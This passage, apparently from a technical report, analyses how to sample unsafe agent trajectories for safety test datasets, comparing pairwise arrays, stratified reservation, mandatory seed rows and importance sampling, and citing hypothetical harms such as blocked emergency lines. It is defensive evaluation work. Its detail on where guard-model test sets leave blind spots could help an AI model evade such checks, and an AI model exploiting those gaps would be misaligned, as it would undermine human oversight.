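The target is the cell in which an agent's repeated fire reports block emergency lines and cause catastrophic, irreversible harm. The calculation assumes the following:

- All 1,000 trajectories show unsafe behavior, have passed the checks and carry the right labels.
- Every cell is equally likely to come up in a draw, and its drafts are equally likely to pass.
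- One trajectory is enough to reach a cell.
- Correct pruning removes 60 percent of the cells, evenly across the grid, and leaves 5,376.
- Each pairwise array has the minimum of 140 rows and is otherwise random.

| Strategy | Cells available | Trajectories spent on them | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 13,440 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Uniform draws after correct pruning | 5,376 | 1,000 | 17% |
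| Uniform draws after pruning that deletes the target | target missing | 1,000 | 0% |
| Half the budget reserved for catastrophic, irreversible cells | 1,120 | 500 | 36% |
| The same, with no cell drawn twice | 1,120 | 500 | 45% |
| The same, after correct pruning | 448 | 500 | 100% |
| One pairwise array | 13,440 | 140 | 1% |
| Seven different pairwise arrays | 13,440 | 980 | 7% |

The figures for random draws use the same formula as before, 1 − (1 − 1/N)^n. They overstate the chance of reaching the target in a real dataset, which also needs safe examples. Only 497 of the trajectories that Li and colleagues released are unsafe, and 497 uniform draws would have less than a 4 percent chance of reaching the target.

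Pruning helps because it spreads the same draws over fewer cells. But removing 60 percent of the grid means cutting many cells that aren't contradictory. The six bans that follow from strict definitions remove only 12 percent of the cells, which would raise the chance from 7 to 8 percent.

Severity and reversibility together divide the grid into 4 × 3 = 12 strata of 1,120 cells each. Splitting the budget equally among the strata would achieve almost nothing, since 83 trajectories per stratum again give each cell about a 7 percent chance of being reached. Giving the catastrophic, irreversible stratum far more than an equal share improves its coverage but lowers the chance of reaching any given cell in the other strata from 7 to 4 percent.

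The 100 percent in the table depends on the ambitious pruning, which leaves 448 cells in the stratum, few enough for 500 trajectories to fill. If developers deleted only the contradictions, 1,070 cells would remain and the chance would be 47 percent, barely better than without pruning.

The harm in the reserved trajectories also has to be as severe as its label. Shang and colleagues define reversibility by how far the affected thing can be restored after the action, so moving a file to the recycle bin is at the reversible end and posting confidential information publicly is at the irreversible end. When they rewrite a scenario, they keep the new version only if at least two of three language models agree that the intended property changed and the others stayed the same. Developers could use a similar panel to catch drafts that are labeled "catastrophic" but describe minor harm, such as the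 loss of an afternoon's work.

Seven pairwise arrays give about the same chance as 980 random draws because their structure affects only pairs. Kuhn and colleagues found something similar in a software example, where a pairwise array covered 75.8 percent of all triples, slightly more than the 73.5 percent covered by the same number of random tests. But it covered only 21.7 percent of five-way combinations, compared with 30.6 percent for the random tests. They suggest that a larger, less efficient array may detect more failures because its extra rows contain more of the longer combinations.

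### Dangers that need only three values

Many dangers depend on only some of the risk categories. Suppose a guard model misses every trajectory in which a corrupted tool result causes irreversible financial harm, regardless of how the agent fails or how large the loss is. Only risk source, harm and reversibility matter here, and they have 8 × 10 × 3 = 240 combinations.

| Strategy | Trajectories | Chance of including the combination |
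|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 1,000 | 98.5% |
| Draws from the catastrophic, irreversible stratum | 500 | 99.8% |
| One pairwise array | 140 | at most 58% |
| Array that covers all triples on these three axes | 240 | 100% |

The pairwise array does poorly because its 140 rows can contain at most 140 of the 240 triples. Uniform draws have a 98.5 percent chance of including a given danger, but they are much less likely to include every danger. Kuhn and colleagues point out that if random tests have a chance c of triggering each of m independent failures, the chance of triggering all of them is only c^m. With 1,000 uniform draws, the chance of including all 80 irreversible combinations of source and harm is only about 29 percent.

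An array of strength 3 on every axis would include them all, but it needs at least 1,120 rows, which exceeds the budget of 1,000. Developers can instead use a variable-strength array, which covers every triple among a few chosen axes but only pairs elsewhere. *Variable strength interaction testing of components* introduced these arrays because complete testing is impractical for all but the smallest systems and earlier arrays had the same strength throughout.

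The lower bound that Colbourn gives for arrays with axes of different lengths implies that this one needs at least 240 rows. If developers ban nothing, 240 are also enough. They can number the values on each axis from zero and write one row for each combination of risk source s, harm h and reversibility r. Two formulas then fill in the remaining columns:

failure mode = remainder of (s + h + 7r) ÷ 14

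severity = remainder of (s + 2h + r) ÷ 4

The resulting list contains all 240 triples and all 568 pairs in the grid. It leaves 760 trajectories for other purposes.

Choosing the triples themselves lets developers ensure that the scenarios cover combinations that include irreversible harm. *Upper bounds on the sizes of variable strength covering arrays* (2019) contrasts variable strength arrays with partial arrays, which guarantee coverage of only a certain proportion of the sets of axes, without specifying which sets. A partial array could meet its target and still omit the combinations that include irreversible harm.

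Software testers usually raise the strength where they expect faults. *Code-Aware Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2019) analyzes a program's code to find closely related parameters and covers those more thoroughly. On average, the method detected 3 percent more planted faults than ordinary combinatorial testing and 25 percent more per test. A developer cannot learn which kinds of risk interact by analyzing a language model's code, so the severity of the harm is a more practical guide to where to raise the strength.

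Developers can also build an array within a single stratum. If every row is catastrophic and irreversible, 140 rows are enough to include every pair of failure mode and harm. One of those rows must pair waste with physical harm, even if nobody has thought of blocked emergency lines, and it has a one-in-eight chance of also having the target's risk source. If developers instead drew 140 different cells at random from the stratum, they would have about a 66 percent chance of including that pair, whatever the risk source.

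Random sampling can also become more even if developers adjust the probabilities as they sample. *Baital* (Baranov, Legay and Meel, 2020) used adaptive weighted sampling for configurable software and reached significantly higher t-way coverage than uniform sampling. This helps most when complicated constraints make some valid combinations hard to reach by chance.

### Mandatory rows

Seeding a row for a known danger takes the fewest trajectories to cover it. Czerwonka's *Pairwise Testing in Real World* explains that a seed in Microsoft's tool PICT can fix every value or only some. For example, a developer could specify waste and catastrophic, irreversible physical harm, and leave PICT to fill in the risk source.

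Seeds also save work when the axes change. Adding even one value can make the tool produce a very different array, and the developer may already have paid people to check trajectories for the old one. The developer can keep those trajectories by entering the old rows as seeds, and then add only what the new value requires. This would have been useful when the lists in *AgentDoG* grew from 32 categories to 47.

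However, PICT uses a seed only if it violates no constraint. If a developer has banned the combination of waste and physical harm, PICT would leave the mandatory row for the emergency-line cell out of the array. Anyone who combines pruning with seeding should check that every seed appears in the finished list, and treat a missing seed as evidence against the ban.

Giving a value more weight is a much weaker instruction. PICT lets a tester weight some values more heavily, but it uses the weights only to break ties between values that would cover equally many new combinations. Czerwonka notes that if no ties occur, the weights have no effect. A developer who gave "catastrophic" ten times the weight of "minor" might therefore get about as many catastrophic scenarios as before.

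### Changing the assumptions

The assumptions behind the main calculation are too optimistic for a difficult cell. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Strategy | Original assumptions | Target passes the checks 5% of the time | Pruning deletes 10% of coherent cells | Ten trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 7% | 0.7% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Seven pairwise arrays | 7% | 0.7% | 7% | 0.7% |
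| Uniform draws after pruning | 17% | 1.8% | 17% | 1.9% |
| Half reserved, no cell drawn twice | 45% | 4% | 45% | 4.5% |
| Half reserved, after pruning | 100% | 10% | 90% | 11% |
| Mandatory row | 100% | 95% after 59 attempts | 100% | 100% |

For the low pass rate, the calculation assumes that drafts for other cells pass 52 percent of the time, as in *AgentDoG*. A thousand accepted trajectories then take about 1,920 drafts, which the developer spreads over the available cells without extra attempts for cells whose drafts fail. Every strategy except the mandatory row becomes about ten times less likely to reach the target.

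Retries help only strategies that work from a list. A developer who reserves trajectories for 448 named cells can see which ones are still empty and keep trying. The target would take 20 attempts on average. With random draws from the whole grid, an empty cell doesn't stand out, because most cells are empty.

The 10 percent error rate has little effect on uniform draws after pruning. The target has a one-in-ten chance of being deleted, but if it survives, there are fewer other cells to draw, so the overall chance stays at about 17 percent. Pruning can therefore look beneficial on average even when it makes mistakes, but the damage appears over repeated batches. With half the budget reserved, developers who had not pruned could fill all 1,120 cells in three batches if they never repeated one, while those who had pruned would still have a 10 percent chance of missing the target after a hundred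 batches.

The last column assumes that a developer selects 100 cells, or 50 when only half the budget goes to the stratum, and writes ten trajectories for each. For the arrays, the developer uses only 100 of one array's 140 rows, because ten trajectories for every row would exceed the budget. The developer has to plan this repetition, because the probability that 1,000 uniform draws hit a given cell ten times is less than one in a quadrillion.

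The ranking is the same in all three cases. Mandatory rows rank first, followed by the reserved stratum with pruning, then the reserved stratum alone. Uniform draws and pairwise arrays tie for last.

The ranking changes if pruning errors fall mainly on cells that look odd. If the emergency-line cell survives pruning only 30 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of three tempting bans, pruning reduces the reserved stratum's chance of including it from 45 to 30 percent. With uniform draws, pruning makes the target less likely to be sampled once its chance of surviving falls below about 40 percent. A low average error rate is therefore not enough to justify aggressive pruning.

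### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Reserving half the budget for grave cells produces a dataset that looks nothing like ordinary use. Developers who also want to know how often an agent would fail in practice can correct for this with importance sampling, which reweights the results much as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does:

estimated failure rate = average of (failure × natural probability ÷ sampling probability)

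Here, "failure" is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the estimate remains unbiased and needs fewer samples than plain random testing.

Suppose one real task in 1,000 could lead to catastrophic, irreversible harm, and the agent handles 20 percent of those tasks unsafely. The agent would then fail this way in 2 of every 10,000 tasks. A developer who tested 1,000 ordinary tasks would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no such failures.

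If the developer instead ran half of those tests on the dangerous tasks, the agent would fail in about 100. These tasks would make up half of the sample but only a thousandth of real use, so each failure would get a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 1/500. The estimate would be 100 × 1/500 ÷ 1,000, or 2 in 10,000, with a typical error of about 9 percent of that value.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) develops a version of importance sampling for systems that, like agents, make long sequences of decisions. The method adapts the sampling probabilities to the system's current state. On four test systems, it estimated failure rates more accurately than plain random sampling or earlier forms of importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial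 Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee on how far the estimate is likely to be from the true rate after a limited number of samples.

These methods are harder to apply to scenarios that language models invent. The formula requires each scenario's natural probability, and nobody knows how often an agent in real use would block emergency lines. If the developer's guess is ten times too high, that scenario's contribution to the estimate will be too.

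Adaptive methods must also find many failures before they can learn where failures occur, which the 2020 survey lists as a limitation. They can learn little from a cell that has never produced a failure, and the learned test orders in M3-Test have the same weakness. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) reduces the number of runs by treating the search for failures as an optimization problem, but a search can explore only the scenarios its inputs can describe.

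The ideal sampling distribution for estimating a failure rate draws failures in proportion to how often they naturally occur. Like Neyman allocation, it therefore produces few samples of rare, deadly failures unless developers include severity in the calculation.

### Weighting cells by risk

Risk-weighted coverage does this by counting each cell according to its expected harm:

risk-weighted coverage = sum of (likelihood × harm) over covered cells ÷ the same sum over all valid cells

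Unlike full-cell coverage, this measure gives grave cells extra credit. But both factors are usually guesses, as in this invented example with four cells.

| Cell | Guessed occurrences per million tasks | Harm score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiled document | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Wrong payment | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Laboratory fire | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Blocked emergency lines | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

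A dataset with only the first three cells scores 100 percent. If blocked lines actually occurred once in ten million tasks, their weight would be 100,000 and the score would be 62 percent. The score would be 94 percent if they occurred once in a hundred million tasks, and 14 percent if they occurred once in a million. Whether the dataset looks nearly complete or nearly useless therefore depends on frequencies that no developer can tell apart by intuition.

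In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) ranked 1,000 road images by risk to choose 200 for testing a pedestrian detector. Hüger weighted each hazard, such as darkness or a pedestrian partly hidden by a vehicle, based on its severity, how often it occurs, how hard it is to detect and how likely people are to trust the system too much. GPT-5.5 suggested hazards, and a manual review reduced them to a short list.

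The selection raised the share of chosen images in which the detector missed a pedestrian under a listed hazard from 34.0 percent with random sampling to 98.5 percent. Most of this improvement came from choosing images with listed hazards, because the detector missed someone in nearly all of those anyway. Only 366 of the 1,000 images had a listed hazard. A random sample of 200 would contain about 73 of them, and the detector missed a pedestrian in 68.

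The risk ranking chose none of the three images with glare among the 1,000, while the random sample happened to include one. Glare had a weight of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for small or distant pedestrians. The 249 images with such pedestrians were enough to fill all 200 places, so an image with glare alone could not be selected. Hüger explains that glare received a low weight partly because it was uncommon in the sample, which is a poor reason to look at it even less. The ranking also left out pedestrians at crosswalks because no available signal could identify them reliably.

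Hüger's remedy is to report how well the test set covers each hazard alongside the overall result, so a reader can see that glare is missing. This only reveals gaps in coverage for hazards that someone has listed.

Even carefully chosen weights can understate grave harm. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a weight of 2.5 to tools that make reversible changes, such as drafting text, and 5.0 to tools that make irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. In a simple sum, two drafting tools would count as much as one wire-transfer tool. The paper rejects such a sum because an agent with dozens of harmless read-only tools could rank among the most dangerous. Adding up weights causes the same problem in the five-axis grid, where a dataset with no catastrophic, irreversible cells could still score 52 percent even if each of those cells counted ten times as much as any other.

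Qin and colleagues describe a coverage measure for software testing that weights single values at 0.57, pairs at 0.29 and triples at 0.14. These weights roughly follow how many conditions had to combine to cause past software failures, and they do not account for harm. A 140-row pairwise array of the five-axis grid would score about 91 percent on this measure while containing only 1 percent of the cells.

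*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a separate limit for each level of severity on how often any type of scenario may cause harm at least that serious. Good results on minor harms then cannot compensate for bad results on deadly ones. Agent developers could likewise report coverage separately for each of the 12 strata. They could see that a stratum is nearly empty without estimating how often each type of scenario occurs, though they would need those estimates to compare failure rates with a limit.

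Developers who prefer a single score can at least set a minimum likelihood, so that no valid cell has a weight of zero. In the example with four cells, a minimum of one occurrence in a hundred million tasks would give blocked emergency lines a weight of 10,000. The dataset without them would then score 94 percent instead of 100, giving developers a reason to check what was missing.
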